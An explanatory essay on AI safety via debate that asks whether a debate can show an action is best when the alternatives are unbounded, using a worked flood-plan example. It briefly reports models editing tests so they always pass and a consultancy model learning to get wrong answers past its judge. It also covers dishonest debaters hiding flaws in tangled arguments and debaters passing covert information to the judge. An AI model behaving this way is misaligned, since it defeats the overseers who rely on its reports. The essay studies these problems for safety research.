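# Debating "A or B" versus "is this the best action" when the alternatives are unbounded

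## How AI debate works, and what it means to debate an action

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that human overseers cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which debater won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have since developed it.

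Part of debate's appeal is that people could use it to make decisions, such as which research plan to follow, which policy to adopt, or what an AI system should do next. But the judge compares only the two plans in the debate, and calling one of them the best is a claim about every other plan, including those nobody has thought of. There are nearly always more possible plans than debaters, so the plan that wins may not be the best one.

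### Work that overseers cannot check

Irving and colleagues start by ranking tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling photographs, which the AI system learns by imitation. Next are tasks a person cannot do but can judge. Few people could steer an awkwardly controlled robot through a backflip, but most could say which of two attempts looks more like one. Harder still are tasks a person cannot judge even after seeing the result. A second AI system might point out a flaw, but the person then has to know whether the flaw is real. That requires someone to criticise the criticism, and so on, and a debate turns this chain into a game.

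*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Much recent progress in AI has come from tasks that avoid this problem because a computer can check the result, such as whether a number is right or a program passes its tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a contrasting example, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) does a social science research project. The agent makes many choices, most of them with several plausible alternatives, under unwritten rules such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper very hard to judge. The judge's mistakes are also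 harmful because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
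3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater's reward depends on the verdict alone. The game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

The judge needs a rule for choosing the winner at the fourth step. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction in ordinary language, such as that the winner is the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Each debater chooses its own answer at the second step, rather than defending an assigned side as a barrister or school debater does. To win, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. This keeps debates short, since the two sides can go straight to the point most in dispute.

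The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other, which the game relies on. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty that could be written into the reward beforehand, and two debaters with a shared interest could settle on a consistent but false story.

In consultancy, one AI system argues to the judge without an opponent. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to see how much of any benefit comes from having an adversary and how much comes from hearing a capable system explain itself.

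### What the debate is for

In the original proposal, two AI systems debate mainly to produce a training signal, rather than to advise decision-makers each time they have a question. In reinforcement learning, the standard technique here, a system tries many responses and the training process makes the rewarded ones more likely, with debate supplying the reward.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both sides of a debate. As "Alice" it wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it wrote a critique of that solution. A smaller Gemini model, which was not trained, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice should win. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how the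 players should play. The researchers also trained a model without Bob, a set-up close to consultancy, and it soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. The judge was much harder to fool when Bob was present.

After training, the system can stop after the second step and give its opening answer. If training has worked, it has already pushed the system towards answers that survive attack. The system could still debate internally to improve an answer, but Irving and colleagues do not require this. They also do not expect people to judge every training debate, because a model that has learned to predict human verdicts could judge most of them.

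A person who asks the trained system what to do sees one proposal and no rival. Any assurance that the proposal beats the alternatives therefore has to come from training, and depends on which alternatives the opponents raised there.

Some problems also require methods other than debate. The post that announced the proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes debate as a source of training signal for complex goals and warns that it does not make those goals robust, for example when the system meets situations unlike those in training. Buhl and colleagues address this warning in their design for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They would keep training the system by debate after deployment, because a system that debates well during training may not do so later.

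### Lying and refuting a lie

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can and look for points the other has missed.

One of their examples shows why the claim might hold. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but can ask Alice for the number below half a billion and subtract to get the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can choose where the error is but cannot avoid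 it, and the judge has done little more than add, subtract and test one number.

The example assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong. The theory in the 2018 paper gives debaters unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described what is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. As a result of this limit, a dishonest debater can make an argument so large and tangled that an equally capable opponent cannot find the flaw.

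Li and colleagues offer a partial solution. Suppose that a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers in a field support it, and that Alice says two thirds of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half the papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on her list of supporters. Bob can pick a paper from her list at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching an error, without knowing where the errors are. Repeated debates make it very likely that he will catch one. If Alice had instead claimed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false entry could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, so Alice has to make an argument that small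 errors would not overturn. Where such arguments exist, Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. The protocol does not help with questions that depend on one fragile piece of evidence.

Proofs of this kind take the judge's answers to simple questions as given. Whether actual judges are good enough is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues stress. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater could exploit that. The answer may also depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human participants move past mistaken beliefs, while weaker language models showed no comparable gains in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. So the central claim could be true when the judge is a careful person but false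 when it is the cheap model that a company would prefer to use.

### From answers to actions

Some questions about what to do fit the debate game without changes. One example in the 2018 paper is "Should we interview Eve?", with her résumé as background. The question has two possible answers, so a debater who refutes one establishes the other. Many experiments have used two-answer questions. Kenton and colleagues describe earlier work that trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers and, half the time, told them to defend the wrong one.

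Now suppose the question is what to do about the vacancy Eve applied for. The employer could interview her, advertise again at a higher salary, promote someone, split the work between two colleagues or decide that the job is unnecessary. Nobody gives the debaters this list, and it could go on indefinitely. An option is any possible action or plan, even one nobody has thought of. A proposal is an option that a debater has put before the judge. When the question was whether to interview Eve, every option was also a proposal, but for the vacancy there may be two proposals and any number of options, so showing that one proposal is bad does little to show that the other is good.

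The board game Go, which Irving and colleagues use as a model for debate, is an intermediate case. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is the best one. But a second copy of the program can reply, the first can answer the reply, and at the end of the game the novice only has to compare scores. "What is the best move?" is a question about an action, but the rules of Go define in advance which moves are available and what counts as winning, while an employer has no such rules.

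Debate's proponents nevertheless describe it in terms of finding the best action. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of how best to deal with climate change if the aim is a healthy climate in a hundred years. Following an AI system's advice for a century before deciding whether to reward it would be too slow for training, and very harmful if the advice was bad. In a debate, two systems each propose a course of action and argue that their own is better. The judge can give the reward the same day because it depends on a judgement about the two proposals instead of the actual outcome. Everitt and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the winning answer is correct.

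The 2018 paper briefly extends the game to actions. A system that acts step by step, such as one operating a robot, can work out each action only after taking the one before. Irving and colleagues therefore call for one debate per action during training, and the trained system can again act without debating. This suits a robot arm well enough. It is less clear how it applies to a plan whose early steps make sense only in view of later ones, since a judge who looks at the first step alone may prefer a different one that leads to nothing useful.

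The alternative is to treat the whole plan as one answer, and the paper describes a method for answers that are too long for the judge to read. Its example is a hundred-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds. Each debater fixes its full answer at the start, then reveals small parts of either answer as needed. If Bob's document contains something harmful, Alice can warn the judge about it without revealing most of the text. The method works only if neither debater can fake the parts it reveals. Irving and colleagues left both extensions, to actions and to long answers, for future work.

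AI agents already carry out some plans of this size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. One job that Buhl and colleagues imagine for their research system is deciding how a program that lets an AI model operate a computer should store the model's working context. An engineer could quickly name a few designs, but nobody could list every possible one.

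Neither extension deals with that. Revealing a long answer piece by piece helps with a written plan, and holding one debate per action helps with a sequence of choices, but the judge still hears only what the two debaters bring up. The central claim does not solve this problem by itself, because it concerns lies. Alice may be telling the truth when she says that her plan is better than Bob's, even if a far better plan goes unmentioned. If she says that no plan is better than hers, she may be wrong, but someone has to find a better plan to refute her.

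Even a debater that finds a better option may keep quiet about it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict usually leaves debaters free to choose which true things to present and how to frame them. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater uses this freedom to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter without hurting its chances of winning. The paper does not study the choice of plans, but a debater with a comfortable lead has similar room to leave out a third option that would beat both proposals. A judge who correctly prefers Alice's plan to Bob's may therefore still not know how it compares with all the others.

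## Three claims about an action: better than a rival, best, and good enough

Suppose a town wants to reduce the damage from its river's floods. It could build a levee (a bank of earth along the river), install pumps, buy the lowest houses and clear them, or do nothing. Each option has a value from 0 to 100 that reflects everything the town cares about, including cost and disruption. The levee has a value of 40, the pumps 55, the buyout 80, and doing nothing 30. These numbers are invented, and a real judge would not have them, but they help to separate three claims that are easy to confuse. Below, v(x) is the value of option x.

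| Claim | Meaning | Is it true of the pumps? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise claim: A is better than B | v(A) > v(B) | Yes, if B is the levee, since 55 > 40 |
| Best-action claim: no available option is better than x | v(x) ≥ v(y) for every available y | No, since the buyout is worth 80 |
| Good-enough claim: x meets a fixed standard t | v(x) ≥ t | Yes if t is 50, no if t is 60 |

Suppose one debater proposes the levee, the other proposes the pumps, and nobody mentions the buyout. The judge correctly picks the pumps over the levee. But the pumps are not the town's best option, because the buyout scores 25 points higher.

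### Which claims follow from which

An action can beat a rival without being the best or even good enough. The levee beats doing nothing, and the pumps beat the levee, but neither is the best action. If the town needs a score of at least 60, neither is good enough.

A best option is at least as good as any rival a debater could name, but it may not be strictly better, because another option could have the same score. It may also not be good enough. If the town needed a score of 90, the buyout would still be its best option but wouldn't meet that standard. An option can also be good enough without being best, as the pumps are when the standard is 50, since they meet it but score lower than the buyout.

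Some combinations of these claims do imply others. If the pumps are good enough and the buyout is better than the pumps, then the buyout is good enough. If the best option is not good enough, no option is. When the two proposals are the only options, as with whether to interview Eve, the better one is also the best. With more options, the debate settles only one of the comparisons needed to show that an action is best.

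### Refuting a best-action claim and confirming it

Someone can refute the claim that the pumps are best by naming the buyout and showing that it is better, but confirming the claim requires ruling out a better option anywhere in the set. Irving and colleagues give the example of asking where to go on holiday. A person who hears only "Alaska" cannot tell whether a better answer exists, but a second debater can reply with "Bali". An opponent who is free to name any rival can therefore test a best-action claim. If the opponent names nothing better, either nothing better exists or the opponent did not think of it.

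Checking every option is rarely possible. A real flood plan would involve many decisions, such as which streets to protect first, how to pay for the work and what to build upstream. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 choices each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Adding another step with 10 choices would increase that to more than 30,000 years.

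Board games produce even larger numbers. The social scientist Herbert Simon estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ ways. In *Satisficing* (2022), Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs put the number of complete games at about 10¹²⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

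An argument can sometimes cover many options at once. If the town's engineers show that every plan with a certain first step is worth less than 80, they have covered 10¹⁹ plans without examining each one. A ceiling on the possible values is even more useful, because any option that reaches it must be best. Simon notes that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate. Nothing in chess is worth more than a win, so the player knows the move is best without looking at the others.

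Arguments like these depend on knowing what is in the set. The rules of chess determine every legal move, and the 10²⁰ plans are only those made from the ten choices listed at each step. If nobody thought of paying upstream farmers to let their fields flood, none of the 10²⁰ plans includes it. Artinger and colleagues distinguish problems where the possibilities are known but too numerous to manage from problems where nobody can say in advance everything that might happen. Choosing a flood plan involves both difficulties, and a faster computer helps only with the number of possibilities.

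### Sets with no best option

A finite list of scored options always has a best member, or several tied for best. An infinite set may not have one. Suppose a law forbids the town to buy all the low ground but lets it buy any smaller area, and a plan that leaves out 1/n of a hectare is worth 80 − 1/n. Leaving out a whole hectare is worth 79, and leaving out a hundredth is worth 79.99. No plan reaches 80, and every plan has another slightly better than it, so none is the best. In a debate, the second speaker could always win by offering to buy a little more land, even when the difference was too small to matter.

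The town could avoid this by asking whether a plan comes within 0.1 points of every other available plan. The plan that leaves out a tenth of a hectare passes, because it is worth 79.9 and no plan reaches 80. But this is still a claim about every option, so it is almost as hard to confirm as the original claim.

A margin does not help when values have no upper limit. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces an example by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a bottle of wine improves forever and its owner has to decide when to drink it. Suppose each year adds the same amount to the pleasure of drinking it. Waiting another year is then always better than opening the bottle now, but an owner who acts on that correct comparison every year never drinks the wine, which is the worst result. Philosophers of religion consider a similar case when they ask what God could choose to create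 if there were an infinite series of better and better worlds, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* lists among its topics.

### What "best" leaves open

Even with a short list of options, a claim that an action is best is incomplete until someone says who is choosing, by when, with what information and by whose values.

The buyout is an option only if the town has the money and legal power to carry it out. A national government might have both, and might also be able to build a dam that the town could not. Time limits the options too. In the holiday debate of Irving and colleagues, Alice objects to Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Who is right depends on the departure date. If the buyout takes four years, it cannot reduce next spring's flood damage, and the pumps may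 be the best option for doing that. The judge may also run out of time to think. The economist Amartya Sen points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose whether or not they have completed their judgement.

Information affects even the comparison between the levee and the pumps. Suppose the pumps are worth 70 if the electricity stays on during a flood and 10 if it fails, and the chance of failure is one in four. Their average value is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55. If the levee is worth 40 in either case, the pumps are better on average but the levee is better in the worst case. Simon lists both maximising the expected value and making the worst outcome as good as possible among the classical definitions of rational choice. Two debaters who use different rules could therefore agree on every fact about the pumps and still disagree about whether to install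 them.

The ranking also depends on whose values count. Simon observes that a group may need to score each option separately for each member, because members' preferences can differ. Suppose the owners of the lowest houses prefer the pumps, everyone else prefers the buyout, and both groups rank the levee and doing nothing below both of those options. Without an agreed way to weigh one group's preferences against the other's, the council may be unable to rank the pumps against the buyout.

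Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes best options from maximal ones. An option is best, or optimal, if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if nobody has judged it to be worse than any other. In the council's case, the pumps and the buyout are both maximal and neither is best. When options have numerical scores, a maximal option is also best, because any two numbers can be ranked. Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a maximal option. In a debate, then, "nothing is better than the buyout" may be true even though "the buyout is at least as good as everything else" is not, so the judge's instructions have to specify which of the two the winner has shown.

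### Asking for good enough instead

The good-enough claim does not involve other options, so someone can check that the pumps are worth at least 50 without having heard of the buyout.

Simon made the general case for choosing in this way. Economic theory at the time assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can work out which option is best. He found no evidence that people do these calculations in choices of any complexity. In his alternative, a person sets an "aspiration level", examines options one after another and takes the first that meets it, without needing to check whether another would be better. Economists and psychologists now call this satisficing. It can save a lot of work. When Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, out of roughly 10²⁴.

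Simon considered the objection that a house seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. He replied that offers often come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more. He added that if extra money matters much less to the seller above a certain point, dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a close enough approximation.

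Simon showed that the seller's standard, the lowest acceptable price on any day, should equal what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose a dealer will certainly pay $15,000 on the last day. The day before, the seller should refuse anything lower. If that day's offer is equally likely to be $12,000 or $20,000, the seller will end up with $20,000 half the time and $15,000 the other half, an average of $17,500. One day earlier, then, the seller should hold out for at least $17,500. As Simon acknowledged, this calculation requires almost complete information about future offers, and a seller without it can only start high and adjust. So a sensible standard depends on the alternatives, even though the claim that an action is good enough doesn't refer to them.

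The town has the same problem. If it sets a standard of 60 and considers only the levee and the pumps, both fail. In Simon's account, people in this position may lower their standard or look for more options. The town could lower its standard to 50 and choose the pumps, or keep looking and perhaps find the buyout.

The main objection to satisficing is that a low standard can mean losing a great deal of value. A town that stops at the pumps because they meet a standard of 50 gives up 25 points, and a town that accepts 40 and happens to consider the levee first gives up 40 points. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, makes a related objection to the moral view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Every version he formulates allows people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. With a standard of 50, for instance, the mayor would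 be allowed to cancel a buyout already under way and install pumps instead.

The objection is strongest when the better option is already known. According to *We Are Optimizers*, satisficing is hard to defend then, and more plausible when someone has to search for the best option. Artinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from more than sixty years of research. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when people know the options and the probabilities, but satisficing can do better than more complex methods when nobody can determine the best action.

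There is also a moral argument for asking whether an action is good enough, separate from the effort of searching for the best one. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) defends the view that morality requires only an adequate level of value. Going beyond that level may be admirable, but a duty always to do the most good would demand large sacrifices and leave people very little freedom. This is a stronger reason to use a good-enough standard when judging whether the council has neglected its duty than when the council is deciding what to build.

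A judge who has seen both the pumps and the buyout therefore has little reason to settle for the pumps because they score above 50. A standard is more useful to a judge who has seen only the levee and the pumps, has correctly picked the pumps, and must decide whether to ask for more proposals. If the standard were 75, the town would keep looking until someone thought of the buyout, but if it were 85, the town would be looking for a plan that does not exist. A town that does not know its options cannot tell whether any plan can meet the standard it has chosen.

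## Why two moves can be enough to test whether an option is best

A best-action claim covers every available option. Irving and colleagues use the holiday example to argue that one comparison can still be enough to test the claim if an opponent chooses what to compare.

### The holiday argument

Alice speaks first and proposes Alaska. Bob may reply with any destination, and he proposes Bali. The judge decides which of the two is better, and the debater who proposed it wins. If Alaska is not the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one. Alice knows this before she speaks, so if both debaters play perfectly, she opens with the best destination.

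Alice has a safe opening when the following statement is true:

*There is an x such that for every y, the judge prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.*

Here x is Alice's proposal and y is Bob's. A single y that beats x shows that x is not best, and Bob is looking for such a y, so nobody has to check every possible y. If Bob can name any option and would find a better one if it existed, then his losing means that no option beats x. With the town's 10²⁰ possible flood plans, the judge compares one pair instead of checking a plan against all 10²⁰ − 1 others.

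The number of debaters determines what kind of claim the judge can settle. A single AI system can propose a plan x that meets a fixed standard, as long as the judge can recognise such a plan. A claim that x is the best action must hold for every alternative y, so it needs an opponent who chooses y. Irving and colleagues connect this to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to solve. Problems of the form "there is an x" make up the class NP. Problems of the form "there is an x such that for every y" make up a larger class called Σ₂P, which most computer scientists believe contains harder problems. In both classes, the final check must be quick, but the number of possible values of x and y can be enormous.

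### The game with four flood plans

The town's options were doing nothing (worth 30), the levee (40), the pumps (55) and the buyout (80). Suppose the judge always ranks two options correctly and a tie goes to Alice, who speaks first.

| Alice opens with | Replies that beat it | Winner if Bob plays perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Levee, pumps, buyout | Bob |
| Levee | Pumps, buyout | Bob |
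| Pumps | Buyout | Bob |
| Buyout | None | Alice |

The rule for ties matters because Bob can also propose the buyout. If ties went to Bob, he could win every debate by repeating Alice's proposal, so she would have no reason to prefer one opening to another. If the judge tossed a coin to break ties, the buyout would win half the time and every other opening would lose, so Alice would still choose the buyout.

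The game tests only the first speaker's proposal, so a win for Bob does not show that his own proposal is best. If Alice opens with the levee, Bob can win with the pumps even though the buyout is better than both, because nobody gets to reply to him. A town that wants the best plan should therefore rely on what Alice has learned to open with rather than the winner of a single debate.

### What the argument assumes

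The holiday argument has five premises:

1. The judge ranks each pair of options correctly, if necessary after hearing more argument.
2. If a better option exists, the opponent can find it.
3. The opponent wants to name it.
4. The judge's comparisons are consistent with one another.
5. A best option exists.

The judge does not have to rank the pair correctly immediately. In the exchange about the traveller's passport, the judge might favour Bali at first, then Alaska after Alice's objection, then Bali again after Bob's reply. For this reason, Irving and colleagues end the debate when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure. The "two moves" are therefore the two proposals, and comparing them may take several more moves.

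Some pairs of options may have no ranking. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues would let her win with this argument unless Bob can point to an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by any hard-to-compare advantage of Alaska. If she succeeds, she has shown that Bali doesn't beat Alaska, but not that Alaska is at least as good. If she could do the same against every rival, Alaska would be maximal in Sen's sense but might not be best.

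The harm from a wrong comparison depends on which options it involves. If the judge wrongly prefers doing nothing to the levee, Alice can still win with the buyout, because no option beats it. But if the judge wrongly prefers the pumps to the buyout, the pumps become the only safe opening, and Alice will learn to propose them even though they are 25 points worse. If the judge's only mistake is to prefer the levee to the buyout, no opening is safe, because the levee beats the buyout, the buyout beats the pumps, and the pumps beat the levee. A judge can also create a cycle like this without making any factual mistake, for example by weighing different considerations in different comparisons.

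The judge's rare mistakes matter much more when Bob can choose the comparison. Suppose 1,000 destinations are worse than the best one, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly preferring each of them. The chance that the best destination beats all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Bob usually has about ten wrong answers that would win, and training rewards him for finding them. So a judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen pairs could be wrong about nearly every pair Bob chooses. Further argument helps only if Alice can use it to show the judge the mistake.

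Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate's design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. The judge in this example does badly by that measure. The rule for picking a winner can also be at fault, even when there are only two options. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, treat the choice of this rule as the main problem in using debate to decide between two courses of action. People usually hope that the side with the better case has more and better arguments, but the judge still needs a rule that turns them into the right verdict.

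The two premises about the opponent are just as important. Alice may win with a poor answer if Bob cannot think of a better one or has a reason not to propose it.

### No changing answers

Suppose Alice replies to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues would have the judge give Bob the win, even if Hawaii is better than Bali. Alice claimed that Alaska was the best answer, and Bali was enough to refute that.

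This rule is partly meant to keep debates short. A full case for a holiday destination would cover the beaches, weather, cost and more for every possible place. Irving and colleagues picture this as a tree of arguments and replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. If Alice could switch to Hawaii, the judge would have to start again and compare Hawaii with Bali, and Bob might then switch too.

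The rule also gives Alice a reason to open with her best proposal. Without the rule, she could open with the levee, wait for Bob to propose the pumps, and then win with the buyout. Training would reward her as much as if she had proposed the buyout at the start. This matters because the trained system is supposed to give its opening answer without a debate.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that commitment helps the honest player. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When the players revealed six pixels in total, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. A liar that had not committed to a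 digit could change its story to suit the pixels already revealed, and it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. This is good evidence that it is harder to defend a lie after committing to it, but weaker evidence about finding the best option, because there were only ten digits and the honest player already had the right one.

More recent experiments also hold debaters to their answers. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to consider only whether Alice's original solution was correct, so she could not win by correcting it after Bob's critique. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers assigned each AI debater one of two opposing statements and told it not to concede or abandon that statement, so it could never propose a third answer.

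A ban on switching does little harm in mathematics, where a late correction does not make the original solution right, but it can lead to a much worse choice when someone has to pick an action. Hawaii may still be the best place to go even though Alice thought of it too late. Irving and colleagues accept that the rule would be unnatural in a conversation between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They are interested in the end of training, when both debaters are supposed to use the best available arguments from the start, though real debaters may never reach that point.

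Someone using the debate to make a decision could keep the rule and still use the late idea. The judge would give Bob the win, then hold a new debate that opens with Hawaii. In the flood example, the first debate might open with the levee, the next with the pumps, and the one after that with the buyout. Each opening is better than the last, so the debates must eventually end if the list of options is finite. But the extra debates add back some of the length that the rule was meant to cut.

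### Speaking in turn or at the same time

In the holiday example, Bob hears Alice's proposal before choosing his own, but the debaters could also choose at the same time. The 2018 paper considers simultaneous moves but, as *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out, does not analyse either version as a formal game. Kovařík and Carey do analyse debate as a formal game. In their basic model, both debaters choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns arguing.

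With the four flood plans and a perfect judge, simultaneous openings also lead to the buyout. A debater who proposes it beats any other proposal and ties if the opponent proposes it too. If either debater sometimes chose something else, the opponent could gain by always proposing the buyout, so the only equilibrium is for both to propose it.

Whether the debaters speak in turn or at the same time matters when they are imperfect. Suppose Alice hasn't thought of the buyout and proposes the pumps. If Bob has thought of it and speaks second, he knows he needs it to win. If he speaks at the same time, he has to guess, and he might propose the levee and lose. Speaking in turn therefore tests Alice's proposal more thoroughly. But if Alice proposes the levee, Bob can win by speaking second and proposing the pumps, without ever mentioning the buyout. If he had to choose without hearing her proposal,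 he would have more reason to propose the buyout, because it is the only proposal that cannot lose.

In theory, a judge who hears both options at once cannot settle harder questions than one who hears them in turn. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, Hirsch and Volkovich (2025) study a game that is unrelated to AI debate but has a similar structure. One player defends "yes" and the other defends "no". Each names an item from a huge ordered list, a fast computer program compares the two items, and the player whose item comes earlier wins. The class of problems that can be settled this way, including by asking several such questions in succession, lies inside Σ₂P, the class for two moves in turn.

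The order in which debaters argue can matter even after both proposals are fixed. In a simplified model by Kovařík and Carey, where debaters reveal facts to a judge with limited patience, the debater who argues second never does worse than the one who argues first and can do better. They suggest reversing the order of argument to see how much the debaters' rewards change. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This check would be misleading if it also reversed the order of the proposals, because the second speaker is supposed to win by naming a better plan when there is one.

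Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves as one way to remove any advantage from the order of moves, though they warn that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. They also suggest holding two debates, with the roles reversed in the second, which doubles the judge's work.

### When every opening loses

The holiday argument fails if there is no best option. Suppose the town may buy any amount of its low ground except all of it, and a plan that leaves out 1/n of a hectare is worth 80 − 1/n. Whatever n Alice chooses, Bob can win with n + 1, so every opening move loses.

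The game's answer is correct, since no plan is best, but it is useless for training. Alice loses with a plan worth 79.99 just as she does with the levee, so she can't learn from her reward which is better. Having both debaters open at the same time doesn't help, because the game becomes a contest to name the larger number, which has no equilibrium even if they choose at random. Whatever probabilities Alice uses, Bob can pick a number so large that he will almost certainly win, and Alice can do the same to him.

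The town can fix the game by requiring Bob to win by a margin. If his plan must be worth over 0.1 points more than Alice's, he can't beat her when she leaves out a tenth of a hectare, because no plan is better than hers by that much. If she leaves out a ninth of a hectare, Bob can still beat her, but only by leaving out less than a ninetieth.

The same reasoning works whenever the values have an upper limit. Let s be the lowest number that no option's value exceeds, and let the margin ε be any number above zero. Some option is always worth at least s − ε, and no rival can beat it by more than ε. An opening x is safe exactly when v(x) ≥ s − ε, so Alice may win with a plan worth up to ε points below s. Kovařík and Carey similarly call a debate ε-truth-promoting when optimal play leads to an answer within ε of the truth. No fixed margin helps if the values have no upper limit, as with the wine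 that improves forever.

A margin can also protect good proposals from small mistakes by the judge. Suppose the judge's estimate of the difference between two plans is never wrong by more than 5 points, and Bob has to win by more than 5. The best plan can't lose, because the judge will never rate a rival more than 5 points above it. If Alice proposes a plan more than 10 points worse than the best, Bob can beat it with the best plan, because the judge will still see a gap of more than 5. In the flood example, the pumps would still lose to the buyout, which is 25 points better. This protection requires a limit on the size of each mistake, so it doesn't help with a judge who is usually right but occasionally mistakes a terrible plan for an excellent one.

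The judge also has to estimate how much better one plan is, which is harder than saying which is better. Irving and colleagues face this problem when they suggest borrowing komi from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points to compensate for moving second. A debate could have a similar handicap if judges gave numerical scores, but the paper says it is unclear how to ask for them.

### Two levels instead of twenty

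Irving and colleagues came up with debate while studying amplification, another proposed scalable oversight method. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer, which prepares it to help with harder questions. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Barnes described debate as an efficient way to pursue the same goal of having an overseer who knows everything the AI system knows.

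Debate could be more efficient than amplification on the holiday question. To find the best of 1,024 destinations by amplification, a person could ask for the best in each half of the list and compare the two winners, splitting each half in the same way until only single destinations are left. This takes ten levels of questions, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. About a million destinations would need 20 levels, and the 10²⁰ flood plans would need 67. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas a debate needs only two, one for Alice's proposal and one for Bob's, if the judge can compare any pair. An infinite set cannot be split down to single options, but a debate with a margin can still have a safe opening.

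The system's answers have to be reliable at all sixty-seven levels, since a mistake about one half of the list can eliminate the best plan. The questions may also be hard to write. In the usual form of amplification, people write the smaller questions, or an AI system learns to write them by imitating people. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can still work when there are too many possibilities for any person to think of the right question. If Bob can think of Bali, he does not need a systematic way to divide up the world's destinations.

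They add that amplification could gain the same advantage if the system that writes the questions were trained as an opponent of the system that answers them, instead of to imitate people. It would be rewarded for exposing wrong answers. If the answer was "Alaska", it might ask whether Bali was better, and two levels would again be enough. But it would then have the same job as Bob, who has to find a better destination among all those that nobody has mentioned.

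## Where the options come from, and better ones that nobody finds

The holiday argument works only if Bob can find a better destination whenever one exists. The value of Alice's win therefore depends on option generation, the search for options to compare.

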